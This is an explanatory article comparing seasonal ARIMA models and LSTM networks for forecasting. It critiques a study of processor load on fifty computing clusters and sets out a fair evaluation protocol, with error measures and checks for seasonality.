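# Seasonal statistical models and neural networks in forecasting when their assumptions fail

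## Two kinds of forecaster and what each assumes

A time series is a sequence of measurements taken at regular intervals, such as a river's monthly flow or a computing cluster's processor load every minute. Forecasting it means estimating later values, usually from earlier ones alone. Many series are seasonal, meaning that a pattern repeats after a fixed number of steps, perhaps 12 months or 24 hours. For decades forecasters have fitted small equations, with only a handful of coefficients, to one such series at a time. Neural networks have thousands or millions of adjustable weights, and for a long time they did no better than these equations in forecasting competitions. In 2018 a hybrid of a recurrent neural network and a statistical smoothing method won the M4 competition. *Recurrent Neural Networks for Time Series Forecasting* (Hewamalage, Bergmeir and Bandara, 2019) cites this win as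 the most notable sign that neural networks had become competitive.

Both kinds of forecaster assume that a series behaves in certain ways, and both can fail badly when that behavior changes, for example when a busy computer cluster suddenly falls almost idle. *Using LSTM and SARIMA Models to Forecast Cluster CPU Usage* (Nashold and Krishnan, 2020) compared a seasonal equation (SARIMA) with a recurrent neural network (an LSTM) on fifty clusters and concluded that the network "makes less assumptions about the underlying data structure". The network does assume less about the form of the equation, but it also makes assumptions of its own, which are harder to find because nobody writes them down.

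### Building a seasonal ARIMA model

SARIMA stands for seasonal autoregressive integrated moving average. Here $x_t$ is the value of the series at time $t$, and $w_t$ is a random error at that time, which cannot be predicted from the past.

The autoregressive part predicts the next value from the last $p$ values, each with its own weight:

$$x_t = c + \phi_1 x_{t-1} + \dots + \phi_p x_{t-p} + w_t$$

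With one such term and a weight of 0.6, a value 10 units above the mean leads to a forecast 6 units above it for the next step, 3.6 for the step after, and so on towards the mean. The moving average part, despite its name, uses past errors. It adds $\theta_1 w_{t-1} + \dots + \theta_q w_{t-q}$ to the equation. If the last forecast was 10 units too low and $\theta_1$ is 0.4, this raises the next forecast by 4 units. After $q$ steps, the error has no further effect through this part.

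"Integrated" refers to differencing. If a series has a trend, its mean keeps changing, so the forecaster can model the changes $x_t - x_{t-1}$ instead of the values; $d$ is the number of times this is done. A seasonal difference subtracts the value one season back, $x_t - x_{t-m}$, where $m$ is the number of steps in a season. With monthly data and both differences, the model works on $(x_t - x_{t-1}) - (x_{t-12} - x_{t-13})$, which is this month's change minus the same month's change a year ago. Florida State University's *seasonal differencing* shows algebraically that the two differences can be taken in either order.

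The seasonal terms work like the ordinary autoregressive and moving average terms, but look back $m$ steps, $2m$ steps and so on. Penn State's lesson *Seasonal Models* gives the example of a shop that sells cooling fans. One seasonal autoregressive term predicts this August's sales from last August's, and two terms use the past two Augusts. The full model is written SARIMA$(p,d,q)(P,D,Q)_m$, where $P$, $D$ and $Q$ are the numbers of seasonal autoregressive terms, seasonal differences and seasonal moving average terms.

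The backshift operator $B$ makes it possible to write all of this on one line. It moves a series back one step, so $Bx_t = x_{t-1}$ and $B^m x_t = x_{t-m}$. The complete model is

$$\Phi(B^m)\,\phi(B)\,(1-B^m)^D\,(1-B)^d\,x_t = c + \Theta(B^m)\,\theta(B)\,w_t$$

where $\phi(B) = 1 - \phi_1 B - \dots - \phi_p B^p$ and $\theta(B) = 1 + \theta_1 B + \dots + \theta_q B^q$ hold the ordinary terms, and $\Phi(B^m)$ and $\Theta(B^m)$ are the same kind of polynomial in powers of $B^m$. The ordinary and seasonal polynomials multiply each other, and this produces terms that a reader might not expect.

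A small case makes the multiplication concrete. Take SARIMA$(1,0,0)(1,0,0)_{12}$ with the weights that Penn State uses for illustration, 0.6 for last month and 0.5 for the same month last year, and let $z_t$ be the distance of $x_t$ from its mean. Then $(1 - 0.6B)(1 - 0.5B^{12})z_t = w_t$, and multiplying out gives

$$z_t = 0.6\,z_{t-1} + 0.5\,z_{t-12} - 0.3\,z_{t-13} + w_t$$

Suppose the fan shop sells 100 fans in an average month. It sold 110 this July, 120 last August and 108 last July, which are 10, 20 and 8 above the mean. The forecast for August is therefore $6 + 10 - 2.4 = 13.6$ above the mean, or 113.6 fans. Regrouping the sum as $0.5 \times 20 + 0.6 \times (10 - 0.5 \times 8)$ shows why the term at lag 13 is negative. The model carries over half of last August's surplus, then adds 60% of the amount by which this July's surplus exceeded half of last July's.

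The equation makes four assumptions, the most basic of which is linearity. Nikpour's *From ARIMA to Transformers* describes the autoregressive part as assuming a linear relationship between the next value and previous ones. A deviation twice as large therefore has twice the effect at any level of the series, and the equation sets no upper or lower limit on the values. Penn State's lesson fits a SARIMA$(1,0,0)(0,1,1)_{12}$ to 600 months of flow in the Colorado River, and some of its prediction intervals extend below zero, although the river's flow cannot be negative.

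The model also needs a fixed season length, which the analyst supplies. For readings every 20 minutes with a daily pattern, $m$ is 72, and the standard equation has no terms for a second, weekly season. The series must also be stationary after differencing, which means that its mean, its variance and the correlation between values a given distance apart do not change over time. Finally, the coefficients are constant, so the same weights apply to the whole estimation window (the stretch of history used for fitting) and to the future.

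### Exponential smoothing and the seasonal naive forecast

Two simpler methods, the seasonal naive forecast and exponential smoothing, appear in almost every comparison. The seasonal naive forecast repeats the value from one season earlier, so with a weekly season, the forecast for next Tuesday at noon is the value from this Tuesday at noon. It has no parameters to fit and is the same as the forecast of a SARIMA$(0,0,0)(0,1,0)_m$ without a constant. Exponential smoothing keeps a running estimate of the level and corrects it after each observation by a fraction $\alpha$ of the latest error: $\hat{x}_{t+1} = \alpha x_t + (1-\alpha)\hat{x}_t$. In an example from Portland State University's *Exponential Smoothing Forecasting*, $\alpha$ is 0.3, the forecast was 128 and the actual value was 133, so the new forecast is $128 + 0.3 \times 5 = 129.5$. The formula gives the latest value a weight of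 0.3, the one before it 0.21, the one before that 0.147, and so on. This simplest version forecasts the same level for every future step. Fuller versions, called ETS for error, trend and seasonality, update a slope and a seasonal pattern in the same way. Some of these methods are equivalent to ARIMA models. The textbook chapter *ARIMA Models* derives simple exponential smoothing as the forecast of an ARIMA(0,1,1) with $\theta = \alpha - 1$, and notes that versions with multiplicative seasonality, where the seasonal swing grows with the level, have no ARIMA counterpart.

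### The LSTM and its training examples

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one step at a time and carries a set of numbers, its state, from each step to the next. In the plainest recurrent network the training signal from distant steps tends to shrink towards nothing or to explode. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, reduces this problem with a second, more protected state and three gates that control it. In the notation of Hewamalage and colleagues, where $h_t$ is the hidden state, $C_t$ the cell state and $x_t$ the input, one step consists of

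$$i_t = \sigma(W_i h_{t-1} + V_i x_t + b_i)$$
$$f_t = \sigma(W_f h_{t-1} + V_f x_t + b_f)$$
$$o_t = \sigma(W_o h_{t-1} + V_o x_t + b_o)$$
$$\tilde{C}_t = \tanh(W_c h_{t-1} + V_c x_t + b_c)$$
$$C_t = i_t \odot \tilde{C}_t + f_t \odot C_{t-1}$$
$$h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(C_t)$$

The $W$, $V$ and $b$ are the weights that training adjusts, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry. The function $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\tanh$ maps it into the range from −1 to 1. The input gate $i_t$ sets how much of the new candidate $\tilde{C}_t$ enters the cell state, the forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old cell state remains, and the output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the result passes on. In a network with a single cell, an old state of 0.5, a forget gate of 0.9, an input gate of 0.2 and a candidate of −1 give a new state of $0.2 \times (-1) + 0.9 \times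 0.5 = 0.25$. A forget gate near 0 would have removed almost all of the old state in one step. Because the gates depend on the current input, a network whose training has produced suitable weights can keep its state in quiet periods and drop it after a jump, which a SARIMA equation with constant weights cannot do. A last layer then turns $h_t$ into as many forecasts as the horizon requires.

Training needs many examples of an input paired with the right answer, and a sliding window can produce them from a single series. With ten readings, an input window of six and a horizon of three, readings 1 to 6 form the first input and readings 7 to 9 its answer. The window then moves forward one reading, pairing readings 2 to 7 with readings 8 to 10. A series of length $T$ yields $T - L - H + 1$ pairs for an input window of $L$ steps and a horizon of $H$. Nashold and Krishnan used the same window and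 horizon on 20-minute averages, predicting the next hour of load from the previous two. Fifteen days contain 1,080 such averages, which yield 1,072 overlapping pairs before any are set aside for testing. Training changes the weights step by step to reduce a loss, the average penalty for wrong answers across the pairs.

### Where the network's assumptions are

*t0* (Meyer, Sole and colleagues, 2026), a report on a recent forecasting network, presents flexibility as an advantage of deep networks. They relax assumptions about the structure of the forecast and do not require a split into level, trend and seasonality. Instead, they learn from the data which components matter. But people still choose which data the network receives and in what form.

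The input window is one such decision. A network that receives six readings can only forecast from those six. A two-hour window of cluster load does not include the load at the same time yesterday, so an LSTM with that window cannot directly copy a daily pattern, however strong it is.

Input scaling does more harm when it goes wrong, and it gets less attention. Hewamalage and colleagues note that the squashing functions inside recurrent cells flatten out for large inputs, so inputs need to stay in a moderate range. The usual remedy is to subtract the mean of the training data and divide by their standard deviation. Suppose these are 60 and 5. A load of 30 then enters the network as −6 and a load of 20 as −8, and $\tanh$ turns both into almost exactly −1. Berthelier, Nabil and colleagues (2026) observe in *On the Role of Reversible Instance Normalization* that this method cannot handle a shift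 in the data, because the stored mean and standard deviation no longer apply.

Other schemes base the scale on recent values. *A Review of the Long Horizon Forecasting Problem in Time Series Analysis* (2025) lists several, including the N-Linear model, which subtracts the last value of the window from the input and adds it back to the forecast. Berthelier and colleagues studied a scheme that standardises each window by its own mean and standard deviation, then reverses the scaling on the forecast. They trained the same network under different scalings and tested it on users and dates absent from training. On electricity consumption, with 168 input steps and 24 forecast steps, the mean squared error was 23.55 with training-set scaling and 0.93 with per-window scaling. Part of that gap comes from differences between customers, so it overstates how much the scheme would help a single series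 that changes level. On road traffic, where users and periods differed little, per-window scaling did slightly worse, with an error of 7.30 against 6.51.

The traffic result fits the authors' warning that per-window scaling is a strong built-in bias. It turns two windows of the same shape into the same input even when their levels differ. The level can be useful for forecasting, since a cluster at 95% load, for example, has little room to rise. Scaling based on past values also cannot account for future changes in advance. In the network of Meyer and colleagues, the scale for future values is fixed at the forecast origin, the last time point with a known value, so the network itself has to predict any later change of level.

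The loss determines which forecasts count as good. Suppose a cluster runs at 100% in three hours out of ten, unpredictably, and at 0% in the rest. A network trained on squared error does best to forecast the mean, 30%, even though that load never occurs, while one trained on absolute error does best to forecast the median, 0%. The loss also determines how much each series counts. When Berthelier and colleagues computed the loss on the scaled values instead of the original ones, the error on the same electricity task fell from 0.93 to 0.59. They suspect that small and large series then carried equal weight in training.

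Neural networks also depend on the range of their training data. Hewamalage and colleagues note that recurrent networks are universal approximators, able in principle to represent any relationship, but this does not guarantee accurate forecasts in situations that the training pairs do not contain. An LSTM trained on two calm weeks has no example of what follows a collapse in load, so its forecast there is an unchecked extrapolation. Hewamalage and colleagues describe one attempt to detect the problem, in which a second network extracts features from the training series and measures how far they differ from those of the new series. Pretrained forecasters, which are large networks trained on many series and applied to new ones without further training, address the problem by widening the range of examples.

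### Four ways to be misspecified

A model is misspecified when its assumptions rule out the process that generated the data, so no choice of coefficients would make it correct. Extra terms do not make a model misspecified, because their coefficients can be zero. *Neural networks for nonlinear regression with serially correlated disturbances* (2026) reports a simulation using a network whose errors follow an autoregressive moving average process. The true process had one autoregressive and two moving average terms. Versions with more terms predicted about as well as the correct one, as did a version with one moving average term too few, even though it was misspecified.

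Even a correct model can forecast badly if its coefficients can't be estimated well from the available data. Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026) separated these two questions in *Foundation or Formula?*, using a simulation with nine known processes, one of them a seasonal ARIMA. With only 24 months of history, which is two seasonal cycles, the automatic statistical methods fell back to non-seasonal models even where a seasonal one was correct.

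Misspecification takes four forms that call for different responses. One is the wrong functional form. In one of Ebrahim and colleagues' processes, growth follows an S-shaped curve and levels off, so a method that fits a straight-line drift to the rising part overshoots once the curve flattens. More data of the same kind will not fix this, though a shorter estimation window may hide it.

A seasonal model can also fail by missing a real seasonal pattern or fitting a false one. Nashold and Krishnan found both problems. One of their clusters was busy on weekdays and quiet at weekends, but their SARIMA model included only a daily season, so it averaged the two kinds of day and its forecasts were too low for weekdays and too high for weekends. On another cluster, which switched on and off, the model fitted a seasonal pattern that did not exist.

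In the third case, the series moves to a new level before the forecast origin, so the history shows the change and the forecaster has to use it. Ebrahim and colleagues built such a series with a jump of ten times the standard deviation of the noise, 70% of the way through the history. In a series of 200 values, that leaves about 60 at the new level. A jump that large is obvious, so the test measures only whether a method forecasts from the new level or drifts back to the old one.

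No method can predict a level shift after the forecast origin from the series alone, so Ebrahim and colleagues kept such breaks out of their test periods. Outside information can help, such as a maintenance calendar that lists a planned shutdown, but a better equation or a larger network cannot. Whether a shift falls before or after the origin depends on when the forecast is made. A forecast made at 11:40 cannot anticipate a drop at noon, while one made at 12:20 has the drop in its input. A model that receives new readings every 20 minutes can therefore adjust its later forecasts after the drop, but a model that issues one forecast for three days cannot. A comparison between the two measures the effect of updating as much as the difference between the models.

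A level shift is a sudden change in the mean that persists, whereas a passing disturbance, such as a sensor fault or a brief outage, moves one or a few values and leaves the mean where it was. The forecast should move to the new level after a shift but stay at the old one after a disturbance. The two look identical at the first unusual reading, and it takes later readings or outside knowledge to tell them apart. A cluster that keeps switching between busy and idle fits neither description, because the switching is part of the process. A model with a single mean is wrong for such a cluster from the start.

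### Measuring forecast error

The choice of error measure can reverse the verdict on a forecast, particularly after a drop. Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average distance between forecast and actual value over the $H$ steps of the horizon, in the units of the series:

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\left|x_{T+h} - \hat{x}_{T+h}\right|$$

It is easy to read but does not allow comparison between series of different size. Mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) divides each error by the actual value before averaging:

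$$\text{MAPE} = \frac{100}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\left|\frac{x_{T+h} - \hat{x}_{T+h}}{x_{T+h}}\right|$$

MAPE becomes misleading when actual values are near zero. A forecast that is 5 points too high has an error of 10% if the actual load is 50, but 1,000% if the actual load is 0.5. At an actual value of zero, MAPE is undefined. On one often idle cluster, Nashold and Krishnan's LSTM had an MAE of 5.18 points, which looks reasonable on a plot, but a MAPE of 142%. When a series falls to near zero, MAPE mostly reflects the errors in the lowest hours. It also favours low forecasts, because for a positive series a forecast of zero has an error of 100%, while the error of a forecast that is too high has no upper limit.

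Mean absolute scaled error (MASE) avoids the division by single values. It divides the MAE by the average error that a naive forecast would have made on the history:

$$\text{MASE} = \frac{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\left|x_{T+h} - \hat{x}_{T+h}\right|}{\frac{1}{T-m}\sum_{t=m+1}^{T}\left|x_t - x_{t-m}\right|}$$

MASE divides a forecast's mean absolute error (MAE) by the error of a naive forecast on the training data. The naive forecast repeats the value from $m$ steps earlier, where $m$ is the length of the seasonal cycle, or 1 if the series is not seasonal. An MAE of 4 on a series whose naive error was 5 gives a MASE of 0.8. A MASE above 1 does not prove that the naive method would have been more accurate over the test period, because that period may be harder to forecast than the training data.

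The MASE denominator has weaknesses too. With 24 months of data, it is calculated from only 12 seasonal differences. In seasonal ARIMA simulations by Ebrahim and colleagues, its standard deviation across repetitions was a third of its mean at that length, compared with 9% for 200 months. A level shift within the history also inflates the denominator. If the season has 72 steps, one lasting drop affects 72 seasonal differences, which lowers the MASE of every later forecast even though the forecasts have not improved.

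## SARIMA against an LSTM on fifty computing clusters

Nashold and Krishnan compared SARIMA with an LSTM in July 2020, using MAE and MAPE but no scaled measure. Their study began as a project for a machine learning course at Stanford University. A researcher at Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, gave them the data and described a practical task, which was to predict the highest processor load over the next hour and then add or remove machines to meet it. Nashold and Krishnan added a three-day forecast, which could help a data centre decide what hardware to buy. They concluded that SARIMA was better over three days and the LSTM over one hour. This is roughly what one would expect from the two models, but the study's design allows other explanations, especially for the one-hour result.

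### The clusters and the two models

The data cover fifty clusters over the same 15 days, with one reading per minute on a scale from 0 to 100. Each cluster is labeled with a US state abbreviation unrelated to its location. SARIMA did not converge on the full 21,600 readings per cluster, so the authors averaged them into 1,080 values, one for every 20 minutes. They set aside 20% of these (216 values, or three days) for testing, which left 12 days for fitting.

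Most of the clusters were lightly loaded. The mean load across all clusters was only 12.9, and the standard deviation of the cluster means was 13.9. Some clusters were close to zero nearly all the time and others were busy throughout, while those in between tended to vary most. The study used no differencing because a standard test found the vast majority of the series stationary. The paper acknowledges that two weeks of data might hide a longer trend or season.

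Their final statistical model was a SARIMA(1,0,1)(3,0,3) with a daily season. It forecasts from the previous value, the previous error, and the values and errors at the same time of day on each of the last three days. One fit at 20-minute resolution took 40 to 45 minutes, so they searched for the number of terms on hourly averages, using the Akaike information criterion, which weighs a model's fit against its number of parameters. The best model by this criterion was smaller, (1,0,1)(2,0,1), but the larger one did better in their trials and they used it for the 20-minute data. A lag of one step is an hour in the hourly data and 20 minutes in the final series, so orders that suit one may not suit the other. Their printed formula for the season length is also inverted, giving 8 steps for 20-minute data when a day has 72. This is probably a misprint, since a season of 8 steps could hardly have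 produced the good daily forecasts described below.

The LSTM received six values (two hours) and predicted the next three (one hour). Training a separate network for each cluster took about 30 seconds. Of the combinations of layers and hidden units tested, the best by MAE had two layers with 20 units each and scored 3.45, but several smaller networks came within 0.1 of that.

Two simple forecasts served as baselines. One repeated the last value of the training data throughout the test period, and the other repeated the training mean.

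### Results by horizon and by cluster

These are the averages that Nashold and Krishnan report for their main comparison, with MAPE converted to percentages:

| Model | MAE, one hour | MAE, three days | MAPE, one hour | MAPE, three days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARIMA | 5.38 | 8.64 | 67% | 529% |
| LSTM | 3.49 | 10.6 | 49% | 196% |
| Mean forecast | 9.73 | 10.51 | 158% | 576% |

Over one hour, the LSTM's MAE was 35% lower than SARIMA's. Over three days, SARIMA's MAE was 18% lower than the mean forecast's, while the LSTM did slightly worse than the mean forecast.

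However, the LSTM also won over three days when measured by MAPE, by a wide margin. Most of these clusters were nearly idle, so small absolute errors became very large percentages. On the cluster OK, for example, SARIMA's three-day forecast was off by 6.27 points on average, which came to a MAPE of 491%. Lower LSTM forecasts in the idle hours could account for the whole difference. The paper's preference for MAE was right here, but the three-day result depends heavily on that choice.

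Results also differed widely between clusters, which the averages don't show. WI had a strong daily pattern, and SARIMA's three-day forecast followed it, with an MAE of 3.65 against 9.83 for the mean forecast. On ID the gap was wider, at 2.07 against 11.57. Even on MD, where SARIMA's forecast mixed up weekdays and weekends, its error of 19.12 was little more than half the mean forecast's 35.64. On KY both had an MAE of 0.98, so the seasonal terms did not improve the forecast.

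SD was the worst case the paper discusses. This cluster switched on and off, and SARIMA's MAE was 67.75, against 50.09 for the mean forecast. On a scale from 0 to 100, a constant forecast of 50 would have beaten both, because it can never be off by more than 50 points. According to the paper, SARIMA fitted a false season and treated the switching as a rising trend. If the three-day average of 8.64 includes this result, SD accounts for almost a sixth of SARIMA's total error. Without it, the averages would be about 7.4 for SARIMA and 9.7 for the mean forecast. SARIMA's three-day advantage therefore reflects clear gains on clusters with a daily rhythm, partly offset by heavy losses on a few irregular ones such as SD, VA and MO.

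### Only the LSTM received new readings

SARIMA made its forecasts once, from the end of the training data, and received no readings from the test period. The LSTM's input window moved through the test period, so each new forecast started from the actual load of the previous two hours.

This matters most on SD. Nashold and Krishnan write that the LSTM "could easily handle the sudden drop off in CPU usage", whereas SARIMA could not. But a test period of 216 values, with a window of six and a horizon of three, gives 208 forecasts, or 624 predicted values. For a single drop, the LSTM has to predict only six values at the new level without having seen a reading from it: three in the last forecast before the drop, two in the forecast before that and one in the forecast before that. For every other value after the drop, the LSTM had at least one reading from the new level, while SARIMA had none.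 The result shows that recent readings help after a drop, but not that an LSTM uses them better than SARIMA would.

The paper's plot of SD makes the network look even better because it shows only the first of the three predicted values, the one 20 minutes ahead. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) explains why such plots mislead. If each forecast repeats the latest reading, the forecast curve is a copy of the actual series shifted slightly to the right. Readers notice the small horizontal gap between the curves, but the error is the vertical gap, which can be large where the series is steep.

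The study does not include such an updated forecast, which would have been the natural baseline for the one-hour task. Its last-value forecast kept the final training value for the whole three days. Processor load usually changes little in 20 minutes, so repeating the latest reading might have come close to the LSTM's 3.49 or beaten it. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much of the network's success came from what it had learned.

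Nashold and Krishnan did not update SARIMA because they assumed that repeated forecasts would require repeated fits, two orders of magnitude more than they had made. At 45 minutes per fit, 208 fits would take six and a half days for one cluster and almost eleven months for all fifty. But a SARIMA model can receive new readings while its coefficients stay the same. In their 2022 guide, Hewamalage and colleagues call this updating, and they call estimating the coefficients again recalibrating.

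Since version 0.11.0, statsmodels, the software used in the comparison, has had functions that add observations to a fitted SARIMA model without refitting it. A worked example in its documentation fits a small model to the first 80% of a series of 203 quarterly inflation figures, forecasts three steps ahead, adds the next observation and repeats. The errors were slightly higher than with refitting at every step, but the run took 0.57 seconds instead of 1.7. With one fit per cluster, or about 38 hours of computing in total, SARIMA could have forecast from the same points as the LSTM.

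*Rolling-Origin Validation Reverses Model Rankings in Multi-Step PM10 Forecasting* (García Crespi, Yubero Funes and Alfosea Simón, 2026) illustrates how much the evaluation method can matter, using forecasts of daily airborne particle levels up to seven days ahead at a station in Elche, Spain. SARIMA, which received new readings but kept its coefficients fixed, beat XGBoost, a method based on many small decision trees, at every horizon. In an earlier test with a single split into training and test data, XGBoost's errors were 23% to 30% below those of a forecast that repeats the latest value. When the forecast origin moved through the data month by month, XGBoost's error one day ahead was on average 19% above that baseline.

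They call this a reversal, but the two results are not directly comparable because the single split covered only 2023, the moving origins covered 2020 to 2023, and they never scored SARIMA on the single split. In *Quantifying Protocol-Induced Uncertainty in Comparative Predictive-Model Evaluation*, Monahan and da Silva (2026) ran both evaluation methods on data from the same station and found that the winner did not change.

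Monahan and da Silva's larger experiment is better evidence. They compared SARIMA, XGBoost and the repeated latest value at 425 European and 365 US stations, first fitting the models once and then refitting them every month, and scored both versions on the same dates. Switching between the two methods changed the winner on most horizons at 35.3% of the European and 31.5% of the US stations. The study forecast daily pollution rather than processor load, and it didn't include an LSTM. Still, the evaluation method changed the winner at about a third of stations even though every model was treated equally, so the gap between 5.38 and 3.49 is weak evidence of which model is better when only one received updates.

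### Scores from different test sets

SARIMA's one-hour average of 5.38 also comes from only 150 values, because it uses a single hour per cluster. If the LSTM's test period was the same three days, its average comes from about 31,000 predicted values. One hour can be unusually easy or hard to forecast. On ND, SARIMA's MAE was 4.56 over the hour but 1.11 over three days, although forecasts normally get worse further ahead. On IA, the mean forecast had an error of 0.53 over the hour and 6.98 over three days.

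The baselines suggest the same problem. Nashold and Krishnan give three different values for the mean forecast's average MAE on the one-hour task, without explaining why they differ: 6.54 in the text on SARIMA, 9.73 in the table that compares the models, and 16.78 in the text on the LSTM. If 6.54 was calculated on SARIMA's 150 values and one of the higher figures on the LSTM's windows, the LSTM had the harder test and its advantage is larger than it looks. SARIMA's error would be 18% below its baseline and the LSTM's at least 64% below its own. But part of that advantage would again come from the updates, and the inconsistent baselines make any such calculation uncertain.

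SARIMA beat the mean forecast on 68% of clusters and the LSTM on 96%, which the paper takes as a sign that the LSTM is more robust. However, SARIMA was tested on hourly averages, apparently over the three-day test period, and the LSTM on one-hour forecasts of 20-minute averages. Beating a training mean is much easier with readings from the last two hours than with none from the last three days. Measured by MAPE, the LSTM beat the mean on 84% of clusters.

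The LSTM had another advantage, because the paper compared its possible settings by their average error on the test data and then reported that same error as the result. When many versions are compared on one test set, the best score is partly due to luck. The effect is probably small here, since most of the reasonable settings had errors between 3.4 and 4, well below SARIMA's 5.38.

It is also unclear whether averaging the data improved the LSTM. Nashold and Krishnan first trained it on one-minute data, with 120 readings as input and 60 as output, and they write that it did much better after the averaging. Its MAPE fell from 105% to 49%, but its MAE rose from 2.58 to 3.49 in the final comparison.

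### The LSTM's three-day forecasts

The LSTM's three-day result is hard to interpret because the paper does not explain how it was produced. The network outputs three values, but the task requires 216. The forecast could have come from another network with 216 outputs, or from feeding the predictions back into the input 72 times, in which case errors can accumulate. A score for one of these methods does not apply to the other.

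An error of 10.6 over three days, when the mean forecast scored 10.51, suggests that the forecasts contained almost no useful information. Other networks in the study had similar errors on the one-hour task after something had gone wrong. Some were trained with a dropout rate of 1. Dropout randomly sets some of the numbers inside a network to zero during training. According to PyTorch's *LSTM*, the documentation page for the software used in the study, it acts on the outputs of every layer except the last. At a rate of 1, the second layer therefore receives only zeros and can learn nothing about the input. These networks had an MAE of about 11. Another network, which read all fifty clusters at once, scored 10.61.

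Nashold and Krishnan blame the batch size. They trained the LSTM in batches of 100, which they describe as about 35 hours of data, and conclude that it could not learn dependencies longer than that. But each forecast drew on only two hours of load, whatever the batch size. A batch is a group of examples that the software processes together before it adjusts the weights. One hundred consecutive windows of six values do span 105 values, or 35 hours, but PyTorch treats batch size and sequence length as separate dimensions of the input, and the network's state starts at zero for every sequence unless the programmer supplies another.

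SARIMA's advantage over three days is therefore real in the sense that it beat a mean forecast by a fair margin, but it had access to the daily cycle, unlike the LSTM. The study leaves open how an LSTM with a longer window would have done and whether SARIMA did any better than repeating the previous day.

### A protocol for a fair comparison

A fair test uses the same forecast origins for every model. *Forecasting Daily Household Electricity Demand in a Hot-Arid City* (2026) uses 48 origins, one every seven days, and makes a 30-day forecast from each for 38 houses. That makes 54,720 predicted values per model. Before computing any score, the evaluation code checks that all models have predicted the same combinations of house, origin and day. This check is important because changing the scored dates can change the rankings. When Monahan and da Silva changed only their refitting dates, the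 rankings shifted moderately, by 0.23 on a scale from 0 (no change) to 2 (a complete reversal). In an earlier version, the change had also altered the dates they scored, and the rankings shifted by 0.72.

Origins should also fall at different times. All 48 origins in the electricity study are Sundays, so its next-day scores cover only Mondays. For the clusters, one origin every hour would include nights, mornings and peak hours. Fifteen days of data are enough for a sound test of one-hour forecasts but not of three-day forecasts, because any two three-day forecasts within the same four or five test days share at least one day. The three-day comparison needs months of data. Recording more clusters over the same days would not help much, since a holiday or an outage can affect many of them at once.

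At each origin, every model should have access to all readings up to that point and none after it. A model may use only some of them, as an LSTM with a short window does, but that should be a decision about the model and not a side effect of the test. Scaling or smoothing the whole series before splitting it breaks this rule because it leaks information from the test period into the training data, as Hewamalage and colleagues warn in the 2022 guide. Settings should also be chosen using only data from before the test period. The electricity study reserves the preceding 180 days for this, and a cluster study could reserve two or three days.

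The models then need a common refitting schedule. One option is to update both with each new reading and refit them once a day. Another is to fit both once and only update them afterwards, which takes less computation and shows how quickly each goes out of date. *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (2025) lists other choices that affect such a test: the size of the test set, the horizon, the distance between origins, and whether the estimation window grows or keeps a fixed length. A comparison should report all of them along with the refitting dates. In Monahan and da Silva's European data, moving the refitting dates by 15 days changed which model performed best at 4.9% of stations with three models and at 22.8% with nine. A narrow win under one schedule is therefore weak evidence, and it is sensible to test a second schedule.

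The baselines should include the seasonal naive forecast, which for the clusters means the load at the same time yesterday. It would show whether an accurate three-day forecast on a cluster like WI requires a fitted model. For one-hour forecasts, the baselines should also include the latest reading. Such simple forecasts sometimes perform well. Islam and Mohammed (2026), in *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard*, tested a seasonal naive forecast with an adjustment for recent growth on sales through an online marketplace. For the market as a whole, it ranked second of 19 methods and no other method was significantly better, but for individual customers it ranked 23rd of 25.

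MASE scales errors so that a busy cluster can be compared with an idle one, but a level shift can distort it. In the 2022 guide, Hewamalage and colleagues show a series that changes at the forecast origin. The model's MASE is above 1, which suggests that it was less accurate than the seasonal naive forecast, yet the naive forecast did even worse over the test period. It is safer to also report the model's MAE divided by the seasonal naive forecast's MAE on the same test values. That divisor would be zero for a cluster whose values repeat exactly, so the table should also keep the plain MAE.

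Results should appear separately for each horizon and each type of series. In the European pollution data, the choice of evaluation method affected rankings most at one day ahead and least at seven, a difference that a single average would hide. For the clusters, the types could perhaps be daily, weekly, on-and-off and nearly idle. Islam and Mohammed reassign each customer to a type at every forecast origin, using only earlier data. If the grouping of clusters used test data, a cluster that collapsed during the test would enter the "on-and-off" group because of the event that the models had to forecast.

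Thousands of overlapping forecasts from one cluster are not independent results. Ebrahim and colleagues dealt with this problem when they tested Google's pretrained forecaster TimesFM-3 on 1,000 real monthly series, from up to three origins each. They averaged the errors within each series before comparing the methods across series. The mean MASE was 1.280 for the seasonal naive forecast, 0.923 for an automatically chosen ARIMA model and 0.914 for TimesFM-3. The last two were too close to separate statistically, even with 1,000 series. Fifty clusters can therefore reveal a large difference between SARIMA and an LSTM, but probably not a small one.

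## Checking whether a seasonal model suits the series

A plot of the cluster data would probably have shown that the SARIMA model for SD included a false season and that the one for MD missed the weekly pattern. Checks of this kind take minutes, less time than one of Nashold and Krishnan's SARIMA fits. Each can miss problems, and a level shift distorts most of these checks, so it makes sense to look at the series before calculating anything.

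### Looking for a repeating pattern

An analyst can plot the whole series, then cut it into cycles and draw them on top of one another. For a cluster, each line would cover one day, from midnight to midnight. Lines of the same shape point to a daily season, while two separate groups of lines suggest that weekdays and weekends differ. The full plot also shows level shifts and gaps. But a small daily swing can be hard to see in a plot of 1,080 readings, and people tend to see rhythms in random noise.

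Autocorrelation puts a number on the pattern. It measures how closely values $k$ steps apart move together:

$$r_k = \frac{\sum_{t=k+1}^{T}(x_t-\bar{x})(x_{t-k}-\bar{x})}{\sum_{t=1}^{T}(x_t-\bar{x})^2}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the mean of the series and $T$ its length. For 20-minute readings with a daily pattern, the lag to check is 72. Gupta and Lane (2026), in *Comparative ocean temperature forecasting using SARIMA, ETS, and LSTM*, used this check on monthly sea temperatures off California. At a depth of 500 metres at one station, they found spikes at multiples of 12 months. Yet the yearly swing was only about 0.1 °C in either direction, and the root mean squared error of their SARIMA model was 0.21 °C. A season can be obvious in the autocorrelation and still matter little for the forecast.

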